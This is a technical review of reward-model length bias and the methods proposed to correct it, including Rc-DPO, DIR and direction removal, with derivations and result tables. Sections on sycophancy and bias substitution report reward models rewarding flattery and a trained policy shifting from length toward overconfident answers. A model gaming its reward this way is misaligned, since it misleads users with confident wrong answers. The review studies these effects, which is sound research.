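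Other groups have tested ODIN with different models and data and found weaknesses that its original paper did not report. No other group seems to have tested Rc-RM this way yet. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares its correction with ALBM, a fixed length penalty and two other methods, but not with Rc-RM. It gives reproducibility as the reason for its choice of baselines. The Paper Notes summary lists the code for Cai and colleagues' conference paper as still to be determined.

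The information-theoretic paper also tests its reward models on RM-Bench, a public benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety at three levels of difficulty. Testing Rc-RM independently on a similar benchmark would avoid relying on GPT-4o's rewrites and the uncertainty about test-set size. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the lead over ODIN is stable.

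## From the reward model to DPO: Rc-DPO

Rc-DPO trains a language model directly on response-conditioned pairs, without a separate reward model. In Cai and colleagues' main test, it won more comparisons than ordinary DPO, LIFT-plus or R-DPO for all four starting models, and its responses were shorter than ordinary DPO's. These results are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the loss they used includes the probability of the prompt's own words, and because they told the GPT-4o judge to reward conciseness.

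### Why the partition function no longer cancels

In ordinary DPO, the β log Z(x) terms cancel because both responses share a prompt. In the first kind of response-conditioned pair, the prompts are x and x_v, so the difference in reward is

r(x, y_c) − r(x_v, y_c) = β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_c|x_v)/π_ref(y_c|x_v)) + β log Z(x) − β log Z(x_v)

The last two terms remain, and training cannot ignore them as constants because Z(x) depends on the reward the model is learning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by giving Z and the reward the same parameter subscript.

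The earlier worked example shows how much the missing terms can matter. The chosen response has 200 words and scores 2 on the plain prompt and 1 with a limit of 150 words. The rejected response has 120 words and scores 1 on the plain prompt and 3 with the limit. Write x_L for the limited prompt, which serves as both x_v and x_s. Suppose that these are the only two possible responses, that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5 under both prompts, and that β = 1. Then

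Z(x) = 0.5(e² + e¹) ≈ 5.05 and Z(x_L) = 0.5(e¹ + e³) ≈ 11.40

The optimal policy gives the 200-word response 73% of the time on the plain prompt and 12% of the time with the limit.

| Pair | Difference in reward | Difference in policy terms | Difference in β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, plain prompt preferred | 1.00 | 1.81 | −0.81 |
| Rejected response, limited prompt preferred | 2.00 | 1.19 | 0.81 |

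Without the Z terms, the first difference is almost twice as large as it should be and the second is little more than half.

### A policy over prompts

Cai and colleagues avoid Z(x) by reversing the roles of prompt and response. They take the response as given and define a policy π(x|y) that chooses a prompt for it. This policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(x|y) ‖ π_ref(x|y))

where x comes from π. The algebra is the same as in ordinary DPO, and the optimal policy is

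π(x|y) = π_ref(x|y)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(y), with Z(y) = Σ_x π_ref(x|y)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sum now runs over prompts. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(x|y)/π_ref(x|y)) + β log Z(y)

Both prompts in a pair share the response y, so β log Z(y) cancels.

A language model reads the prompt before the response, so it doesn't directly provide the probability of a prompt given a response. Cai and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to write π(x|y) as π(x, y)/π(y), where π(x, y) is the joint probability of the prompt and the response. The factor π(y) is the same for both prompts and cancels as well. Their final loss is

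L_Rc-DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(x, y_c)/π_ref(x, y_c)) − β log(π(x_v, y_c)/π_ref(x_v, y_c)))] − E[log σ(β log(π(x_s, y_r)/π_ref(x_s, y_r)) − β log(π(x, y_r)/π_ref(x, y_r)))]

Cai and colleagues train on these pairs together with the original ones, for which they keep the ordinary DPO loss. They drop the weight λ used in the reward-model loss, so both kinds of pair count equally.

### When the derivation is exact

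The ordinary DPO loss assumes a policy that chooses responses for prompts, while the new loss assumes one that chooses prompts for responses. Cai and colleagues derive the two separately and don't show that a single language model can satisfy both. It can if its joint distribution is

π*(x, y) = π_ref(x, y)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is one constant, summed over all prompts and responses. The reward is then β log(π*(x, y)/π_ref(x, y)) + β log Z, and the constant cancels in any comparison, whatever the two items share. For a fixed prompt, this joint policy chooses responses exactly as the ordinary DPO optimum does. So both losses are correct for it.

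The exact version has an odd requirement, however. The joint probability π(x, y) is the probability of the prompt, π(x), times the probability of the response given the prompt, π(y|x). Summing π* over responses shows what the prompt probabilities have to be:

π*(x) = π_ref(x)·Z(x) / Z

The prompt probabilities therefore supply the missing β log Z terms. In the example, if the reference policy makes the two prompts equally likely, the trained policy has to produce the prompt with the limit 69% of the time. Learning these prompt probabilities is not useful for an assistant, because users write the prompts.

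Including the probability of the prompt's words also gives the model a new way to exploit the size of the limit. If tight limits appear mostly in pairs where the response violates them, the model can fit many of the labels by assigning lower probability to the text of tight limits, without changing how it responds. As with Rc-RM, using the same limit for both kinds of pair prevents this.

### If the loss ignores the prompt's tokens

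DPO training code normally masks the prompt, so it counts only the probabilities of the response's tokens. Masking doesn't affect the original pairs, because π(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. For the new pairs, masking replaces π(x, y) with π(y|x) and leaves out the difference in β log Z.

This amounts to defining the score as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with β log Z(x) set to zero for every prompt. Ordinary preference pairs don't determine the level of the score for a prompt, so that choice doesn't affect them. But the new pairs compare levels across prompts, so the choice changes what the policy learns from them. With masking, the first kind of pair trains the policy to raise the chosen response's probability by a larger factor on the plain prompt than on the limited one. That is a sensible goal for a model that should follow limits, but it differs from the comparison of rewards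 in Rc-BT.

A length bonus cancels in Rc-RM and the exact joint version, but not with masking, because the bonus then changes Z(x) and Z(x_L) by different amounts. The table adds a bonus for each word to all four scores in the example.

| Bonus per word | First pair, difference with masking | Second pair, difference with masking | Combined loss with masking | Combined loss, exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
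| 0 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.69 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.88 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

A small bonus hardly changes the masked loss, but a large one raises it considerably. With a bonus of 0.05 per word, the policy writes the long response most of the time even when it exceeds the prompt's length limit. Adding the limit therefore barely changes that response's probability, which is the change the first pair rewards. The masked loss thus directly discourages a strong length bonus, while the Rc-RM loss doesn't. This example has only two possible responses, so it can't show how much this matters in real training.

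Cai and colleagues don't say whether they masked the prompt. The Paper Notes summary of their conference paper gives the loss in the same joint form, and the first author's page for the paper doesn't mention any code. Until they release their code, readers can't tell which loss produced the results.

The choice may matter little early in training. At the first step, the policy equals the reference policy, so every difference is zero and every pair has the same weight. If both new pairs use the same limit, the first raises the plain prompt's probability and lowers the limited prompt's, and the second does the reverse. These effects cancel, so the update is the same as with masking. The two versions diverge only as the pairs' weights become unequal.

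### Two other methods that vary the input

*mDPO* (2024) also holds the response fixed when training a policy, in this case a language model that answers questions about images. It compares the chosen response given the original image with the same response given a cropped version that lacks much of the information. This teaches the model to use the image and not just the text of the question.

The loss in *mDPO* contains only the probabilities of the response given the input, so it corresponds to the masked version of Rc-DPO and omits the difference in β log Z. Another term trains the model to keep the chosen response at least as probable as it was under the reference policy. Without this term, the model could satisfy the image comparison just by making the response less likely for the cropped image. The term treats β log(π/π_ref) as a score with a meaningful zero, which again sets β log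 Z to zero.

*IOPO* (2024), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, makes Z(x) cancel exactly. It takes two instructions and two responses, each of which fits one of the instructions, and compares the correct matching with the swapped one. Applied to the length example, the difference inside the sigmoid would be

[r(x, y_c) + r(x_L, y_r)] − [r(x_L, y_c) + r(x, y_r)]

Each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both β log Z terms cancel. In the example, the reward differences (1 and 2) and the differences in the policy terms (1.81 and 1.19) both add up to 3. The model needs neither Z(x) nor the probability of the prompt.

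A developer could use the *IOPO* comparison for length whenever a limit falls between the two responses' lengths. This comparison also avoids Rc-BT's questionable assumption that a response should score higher with a limit it meets than with no limit. It only requires the limit to shift the two responses' relative scores in the right direction. A length bonus also cancels exactly, so the *IOPO* form lacks the masked loss's direct pressure against a strong bonus.

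### AlpacaEval without length limits

Cai and colleagues trained four models with Rc-DPO for five epochs on the OpenAssistant pairs, after first fine-tuning the two base models on separate demonstrations from the same collection. They tested the models on AlpacaEval in the same way as LIFT-plus. The table gives the win rate against the starting model and the mean response length in words.

| Starting model | DPO | LIFT-plus | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
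|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 33.5%, 517 | 31.7%, 184 | 40.4%, 583 | 45.4%, 208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4%, 261 | 25.7%, 196 | 34.2%, 235 | 44.6%, 228 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 46.3%, 436 | 40.2%, 158 | 49.1%, 466 | 58.1%, 202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.5%, 248 | 47.9%, 154 | 42.6%, 216 | 64.3%, 205 |

Rc-DPO's win rate is between 12 and 22 points higher than ordinary DPO's. Its lead over R-DPO ranges from 5 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base to almost 22 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Rc-DPO won 64.34% and R-DPO 42.64%. The published percentages are consistent with 802 instructions, which would give each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points and the difference between two win rates a standard error of about 2.5 points if their errors are independent. The 5-point lead is therefore about two standard errors.

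R-DPO may not have had a fair test on the base models. It is meant to shorten responses, but on both base models it produced longer ones than ordinary DPO did, so its length penalty must have been too weak. Park and colleagues used penalties from 0.005 to 0.5, so there was no single recommended value to copy. On the two Instruct models, R-DPO shortened responses by 10% and 13%, but Rc-DPO still won far more often.

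The win rates also leave out the number of ties. A model that wins 45% of comparisons has improved on its starting point if it ties 20% of them, but has got worse if it ties only 2%. Five of the eight DPO and R-DPO results lie between 40% and 50%, so the table doesn't show whether those models got better or worse. Ties could also distort the ranking of methods, since a method that changes the starting model less will probably tie with it more often.

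### Why the responses became shorter

The new pairs don't directly push the policy towards shorter responses on plain prompts. The table shows how each pair changes the log-probabilities of the two responses at the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight. One unit is the change produced by an ordinary DPO pair.

| Response and prompt | Original pair | Chosen-response pair | Rejected-response pair | Total |
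|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, plain prompt | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Rejected, plain prompt | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Chosen, limited prompt | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rejected, limited prompt | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

On the plain prompt, the new pairs push in the same direction as the original pair and double its effect, including any push towards the longer response. On the limited prompt, they push the other way. If the chosen response is longer, a general tendency to write more, shared by both prompts, gets a net push of 2 − 1 = 1 unit, the same as in ordinary DPO.

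Yet the responses did get shorter, and the results for LIFT-plus suggest one reason. On prompts without a limit, LIFT-plus also produced much shorter responses than ordinary DPO, and even shorter ones than Rc-DPO for all four models. Both methods train on prompts with length limits, and this training may also shorten responses to prompts without them. If so, the shorter responses don't depend on holding the response fixed. But Rc-DPO's win rate rose, while LIFT-plus had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO on three of the four models.

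If Cai and colleagues masked the prompt, the pressure against a strong length bonus could also have contributed. Comparing the masked version, the joint version and the *IOPO* form on the same data would help separate these explanations.

### Results with PPO

Because Rc-RM gives explicit scores, a developer can avoid the problem with Z(x) by training a reward model first and using it for reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues did this with PPO, using Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct as the policy. They tried reward models of two sizes and compared the results as they did for DPO. Each cell again gives the win rate and the mean response length.

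| Size of reward model | Ordinary | ODIN | Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.3%, 671 | 41.6%, 343 | 44.1%, 308 |
| 7B | 40.3%, 597 | 45.0%, 336 | 49.3%, 277 |

With Rc-RM, the policy's responses were less than half as long as with the ordinary reward model, and its win rate was 6 to 9 points higher. Its lead in win rate over ODIN was only 2.5 points with the smaller reward model, which could easily be due to chance, and 4.2 points with the larger one. PPO gave a similar pattern to Rc-DPO without using its loss, which makes it less likely that Rc-DPO's gains depend on a peculiarity of that loss. The results also address a weakness of the reward-model tests, in which GPT-4o wrote all the responses, because here Rc-RM scored responses from the policy it was training.

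### Results with stated limits

Cai and colleagues repeated the DPO comparison with the upper and lower limits from the LIFT-plus tests, which averaged 180 words. Each table cell gives the win rate against the starting model, which received the same prompts, and the mean response length. The table omits LIFT-plus because its responses collapsed under upper limits.

| Limit and starting model | DPO | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
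|---|---|---|---|
| Or less, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 34.0%, 544 | 34.5%, 637 | 44.1%, 177 |
| Or less, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.2%, 137 | 31.9%, 131 | 50.8%, 108 |
| Or less, Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 35.4%, 424 | 47.9%, 519 | 65.0%, 119 |
| Or less, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.9%, 150 | 43.8%, 151 | 64.7%, 90 |
| Or more, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.9%, 681 | 35.2%, 683 | 45.4%, 319 |
| Or more, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8%, 250 | 26.9%, 238 | 60.1%, 263 |
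| Or more, Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 36.0%, 449 | 47.8%, 540 | 45.6%, 430 |
| Or more, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1%, 279 | 47.0%, 247 | 59.9%, 280 |

Upper limits better test whether a model follows the instruction, because a model that always writes at length will meet most lower limits anyway. Trained with ordinary DPO, the Qwen base model met the upper limit 5.7% of the time and the Llama base model 13.6%. R-DPO raised these figures only to 8.4% and 27.7%, while Rc-DPO raised them to 82.0% and 94.5%. The Instruct models could already follow most limits, and after Rc-DPO they met every one.

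Rc-DPO's responses sometimes overshot or undershot by a wide margin, though much less than LIFT-plus's. With upper limits, the Llama Instruct model averaged 90 words, half of what the limits allowed. As with LIFT-plus, the labels never reward a response for using more of the allowed length. GPT-4o still preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 64.7% of the time.

With lower limits on length, Llama-3.1-8B-Base trained with Rc-DPO more than doubled its average length, from 202 words to 430, although 202 words would already have satisfied a typical limit. Its win rate fell from 58.1% to 45.64%, and this is the one comparison in which R-DPO did better, at 47.76%. The gap is about 17 instructions out of 802 and could easily be chance, but Rc-DPO had clearly lost its usual advantage. R-DPO's win rate had hardly changed from the test without limits, so the result reflects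 Rc-DPO's overshooting more than any improvement in R-DPO.

### The judge's instruction to reward conciseness

GPT-4o judged the responses on instruction following, overall semantic quality, and conciseness, which the prompt defined as avoiding redundancy, unnecessary verbosity and irrelevant information. Cai and colleagues call the result a measure of semantic quality, but it also rewards brevity. When they had GPT-4o check the rewritten responses for the reward-model tests, they listed only the first two criteria.

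In their conference poster, Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to better semantics and not to exploiting longer outputs. Longer outputs can't explain it, since Rc-DPO's outputs were shorter than ordinary DPO's. With this judge, the concern is instead that Rc-DPO won some comparisons because its outputs were shorter. This concern is greatest for the two base models, where ordinary DPO's outputs had more than twice as many words as Rc-DPO's.

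Conciseness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R-DPO's responses were only 11 words longer on average than Rc-DPO's, yet its win rate was almost 22 points lower. LIFT-plus produced the shortest responses for every model and never came first, so the judge wasn't simply choosing the shorter response. But methods with the same average length can still differ greatly in length on individual instructions, and responses of equal length can contain different amounts of repetition.

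Hu and colleagues found that language-model judges tend to favour longer responses, so instructing the judge to value conciseness may even have made the comparison fairer. The published results don't show whether the instruction removed the judge's preference for length, only reduced it, or reversed it.

A length-controlled win rate would help to answer this, because its regression uses the verdicts to estimate how strongly the judge favours longer or shorter responses. Suppose a trained model is as good as its starting model at equal length, but its responses are shorter by one standard deviation of the length gap. The tanh function turns that gap into −0.76. If the judge favours brevity with a coefficient of φ = −0.8, the length term is 0.61 and the trained model wins 65% of comparisons. It wins 35% if the judge instead favours length with φ = 0.8. The length-controlled win rate is 50%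 in both cases.

To make this correction, Cai and colleagues would need the verdict and both response lengths for each comparison. Their tables give only averages for the trained models and none for the starting models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, a later paper from the same group, reports length-controlled win rates for FiMi-RM but not for Rc-DPO. Another option would be to match responses by length interval, as AdapAlpaca does.

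## Controlling several attributes, and biases that shift

Reward models can also favour flattery, confident wording and certain formatting, and these features often correlate with length. DIR (debiasing via information optimisation for reward models) can penalise several of them at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting only one bias may lead the trained policy to exploit another, and that standard tests of reward models can't detect this.

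### DIR's objective

ODIN and ALBM penalise a correlation, which can miss curved relationships. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* uses mutual information instead, which is zero only when two quantities are independent:

I(U; V) = E[log(p(U, V) / (p(U)·p(V)))]

Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs, and the response annotators chose is the longer one in 50 of them. If the model agrees with annotators on 45 of those pairs but only 30 of the other 50, the mutual information between whether the model agrees and whether the chosen response is longer is about 0.06 nats. If it agreed on 75% of both groups, the mutual information would be zero.

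Let V be the preference for one response over the other, and let b be the attribute to control. For length, b records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. DIR aims to maximise

I(V; pair) − λ·I(V; b)

where "pair" means the prompt and both responses. Neither term is easy to compute, so the researchers use a lower bound for the first and an upper bound for the second.

For any model q that predicts V from the pair, the mutual information I(V; pair) is at least E[log q(V|pair)] plus a constant. If q is a reward model and V is the annotators' labels, the expectation is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, so ordinary training already raises this lower bound.

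The upper bound uses the network's internal features, h. DIR takes the difference between the two responses, Δh = h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r). The reward model computes its verdict from Δh, and processing can't add information about b, so I(V; b) is at most I(Δh; b). A small classifier q then learns to predict b from Δh, which gives the estimate

E[log q(b|Δh)] − E[log q(b′|Δh)]

where b′ comes from a randomly selected pair. If the classifier can only guess, the estimate is zero. Suppose the two values of b are equally common, and the classifier always gives one of them a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time. The estimate is then 0.42, while the true mutual information is 0.19. The estimate is an upper bound only if the classifier is accurate enough, so training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to lower the estimate. The published loss has a minus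 sign that would raise the estimate, but the accompanying text makes clear that the aim is to lower it.

### What the penalty asks for

Because Δh is a difference within a pair, a reward model can't satisfy DIR's penalty by shifting all its scores for a prompt, which would work with ODIN's. But b has the same value for a gap of one word as for a gap of 200 words.

Defining b by the chosen response also has a less obvious effect. Suppose annotators add 2 points to the longer response in each of the four pairs below.

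| Quality lead of the longer response | Annotators choose | Chosen response's lead, quality alone | Chosen response's lead, length bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Longer | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | Longer | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | Longer | −1 | 0 |
| −3 | Shorter | 3 | 2 |

Independence requires at least that the chosen response's average lead be the same whether it is longer or shorter than the rejected one. A score that measures quality perfectly fails this condition. Annotators who favour length choose a shorter response only when it is much better, so the average lead is 3 when the chosen response is shorter and 1 when it is longer. A score that keeps half of the annotators' length bonus meets the condition, with an average lead of 2 in both cases. Equalising the leads can therefore preserve some of the annotators' bias.

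### DIR's results on length

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. Although the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, the ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench. DIR reduced the correlation to 0.468, which was the lowest of the methods tested but still substantial.

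DIR's scores on the easy and hard pairs in RM-Bench also show how much bias remained. With λ = 1, DIR scored 88.9% on the easy pairs and 47.9% on the hard ones, where the rejected response has the more appealing length or formatting. With λ = 10, the scores were 74.9% and 64.4%. The stronger penalty slightly raised the overall RM-Bench score, from 69.4% to 70.2%, but greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench. The researchers call this over-correction and use λ = 1 elsewhere.

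They then trained two policies with PPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2% with DIR, compared with 63.9% for ALBM. More than three-quarters of DIR's gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. An ordinary public reward model raised TriviaQA accuracy to 49.0%, so much of that improvement doesn't depend on debiasing. For the second policy, which started from Llama 3 without earlier preference training, the average rose from 55.7% to 59.3%, and the gain was spread more evenly across benchmarks.

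DIR's policy also wrote shorter answers on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, averaging 679 tokens against 754 for the starting Llama-3.1 model. It won 54.3% of comparisons with that model, but the judge was told to look for conciseness, as in the Rc-DPO tests. The length-controlled AlpacaEval results for Llama-3.1 are more convincing, with DIR's policy at 19.7% and the next best at 13.2%. For the other policy, DIR led ALBM by only 5.5% to 5.1%.

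The penalty can also go directly into the DPO loss. On ArenaHard, this gave a 49.1% win rate over the starting Llama-3.1 model, compared with 44.1% for ordinary DPO and 46.6% for R-DPO.

### Sycophancy and format

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers created a simple version by adding "Yes, you are right." to one response in some training pairs. They then tested each reward model on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. The table shows results for models trained on data in which 80% of the pairs contained the phrase. Each cell gives accuracy on the ordinary pairs, then on the modified pairs.

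| Share of phrases on the chosen response | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3%, 90.7% | 89.5%, 91.9% | 88.0%, 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3%, 85.3% | 86.3%, 87.5% | 86.2%, 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4%, 79.7% | 86.4%, 84.0% | 87.2%, 86.2% |

When the phrase usually appeared in the chosen response, adding it to the rejected response lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.7 points and DIR's by only 1.0. But in the other two rows, adding it to the rejected response raised DIR's accuracy by about four points, so DIR was penalizing the phrase rather than ignoring it.

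InfoRM compresses the reward model's whole internal representation without naming any attribute to remove. The phrase changed its accuracy by no more than 2.4 points in any row, so resisting this kind of bias did not require naming the attribute. However, InfoRM did not improve the average benchmark accuracy of either policy after PPO. The test also covers only one fixed phrase, which is much easier to detect than flattery that varies with the conversation.

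To test for format bias, the researchers took 71,600 pairs and added a small number in which a bold or list-formatted response beat the same text without formatting. These made up about 2% of the training data, yet the ordinary model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. With DIR, accuracy rose on three parts of RewardBench but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth. Unlike Rc-RM's format test, this one has separate results for formatting preference and accuracy.

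### Penalising two attributes together

DIR controls length and sycophancy together by using a separate classifier and penalty for each. Each table cell gives the result when 40% of the training pairs contain the phrase, then when 80% do. The phrase was in the chosen response 70% of the time. A dash marks an unreported result.

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy with the phrase on the rejected response |
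|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.3%, 65.8% | 0.48, 0.47 | 82.6%, 79.7% |
| Length penalty | 68.4%, 68.5% | 0.42, 0.41 | – |
| Sycophancy penalty | – | – | 88.6%, 86.2% |
| Both penalties | 70.0%, 68.9% | 0.44, 0.42 | 84.4%, 85.1% |

The model with both penalties did better than the ordinary model in every column, but each bias was somewhat stronger than in a model with a penalty for that bias alone. The gain over the ordinary model shrank most for sycophancy at 40%, from 6.0 points to 1.8.

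The missing results are as important as the reported ones because they would show whether penalising length makes a reward model more sycophantic, and whether penalising sycophancy strengthens its preference for length.

### Why a bias might shift

*Reward Bias Substitution* explains why this could happen. Suppose a developer measures several surface features φ₁, φ₂ and so on across a fixed set of test responses, then uses regression to estimate the coefficient g of each in the reward. To correct for length, φ₁, the developer subtracts its part:

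r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g₁·φ₁(x, y)

On the same test responses, the length coefficient is now zero and the other coefficients have not changed. But the policy trains on its own responses, where length may be related differently to the other features.

Suppose the reward is r = φ₁ + φ₂, where φ₁ is length and φ₂ is how confident the response sounds, both measured in standard deviations. Assume both features are normally distributed in the reference policy's responses. With the usual KL penalty and β = 1, training shifts the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the reward. The table gives these shifts before and after the developer removes the length term.

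| Correlation of length and confidence in the reference policy | Shift in length, before and after | Shift in confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 |

The correlation might be negative because expressing doubt takes extra words. In that case, the reward for length was limiting the shift towards confident language, and removing it doubles that shift. The reward model and the correction are the same in all three rows, so testing them alone can't predict the outcome.

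The paper classifies outcomes by how the trained policy's responses change in true quality and in surface features that the developer did not target.

| True quality | Other features unchanged | Another feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Its main theorem is that no score computed from a fixed set of test responses, such as accuracy on RewardBench, can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the test data, the reward model and the correction fixed, and constructs four reference policies that each lead to a different one of these outcomes.

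The proof depends on the test responses coming from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they are sampled from the reference policy and β is known, a tester can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy will do, although this becomes unreliable when the trained policy gives high probability to responses that were rare under the reference policy. It is more direct to train the policy, or at least select responses with the reward model, and then measure quality and the other features. A second theorem shows that this is sufficient, and its proof is almost immediate because those measurements define the outcomes.

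### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The researchers tested the argument by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from a leading public reward model minus a fixed penalty for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measurement | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
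|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% (53–58%) | 52% (47–57%) | 41% (29–52%) |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to the original model's, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. With the larger penalty, the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident. The researchers conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence.

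The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that multiple-choice tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the policy started exploiting a different bias. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the policy might have made more mistakes because it learned to answer too briefly. The researchers did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policy refused more questions. The wide interval for the largest penalty suggests the result varied considerably between seeds.

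Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user. But in the GRPO runs, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it.

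### Biases in current reward models

Fein and colleagues looked for several biases in five public reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

The length test used school mathematics problems with three answers each. The correct answer averaged 171 words, the incorrect one 184, and a padded version of the correct answer 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose the shorter incorrect answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, so this looks like overcorrection.

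Other biases also persist:

- All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- All five were affected by the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.
- When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the model could otherwise judge correctly, it favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
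- Scores also varied with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles.

To reduce a bias, Fein and colleagues look for its direction in the reward model's final internal features. For length, they average the features h of padded answers, subtract the average for concise answers, and scale the difference to length one. Call the result p. They then remove the part of each response's features that lies along p:

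h′ = h − (p·h)·p

If the final layer computes the reward as w·h, the new reward is

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h)

Suppose w·p = 0.5, and p·h is 3 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one. The correction takes 1.5 points from the padded answer and 0.5 from the concise one. If the reward model penalises padding, w·p is negative and the same formula gives the padded answer points back. The method can therefore correct both the usual bias towards padding and an overcorrection against it, without retraining. But it also removes anything useful that lies along the same direction.

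On the mathematics problems, the correction narrowed the gap between short and padded answers. Across RewardBench 2, it lowered the DeBERTa model's rank correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31, although the model had penalised padded mathematics answers. A model can therefore penalise padding even when its scores correlate positively with length across a whole benchmark. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the five-point margin the researchers allowed.

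The same method reduced the biases against doubt and, for three models, the effect of answer order. It did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. The influence of writing style also appears to be mixed up with content. Fein and colleagues conclude that removing a single direction is not enough for these two biases.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

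*Reward Bias Substitution* compares this correction with post-hoc calibration, which subtracts an estimated length curve from the scores. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write 64 responses to each prompt and selected the one that each of the five reward models scored highest. They fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on a separate set of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 mathematics problems. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this is not an independent test of their correction.

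Calibration appeared to succeed on AlpacaEval. With responses to all prompts pooled, it lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 selection compares only responses to the same prompt. The table gives the average correlation within prompts, followed by the length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected reward model's picks.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
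|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

For three of the four newer models, the correlation within prompts was stronger after calibration than before. As with ODIN, a pooled correlation near zero can hide a dependence on length within prompts. The example below shows how calibration can increase that dependence.

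| Prompt | Words | Original score | Score after subtracting 1 point per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 300 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

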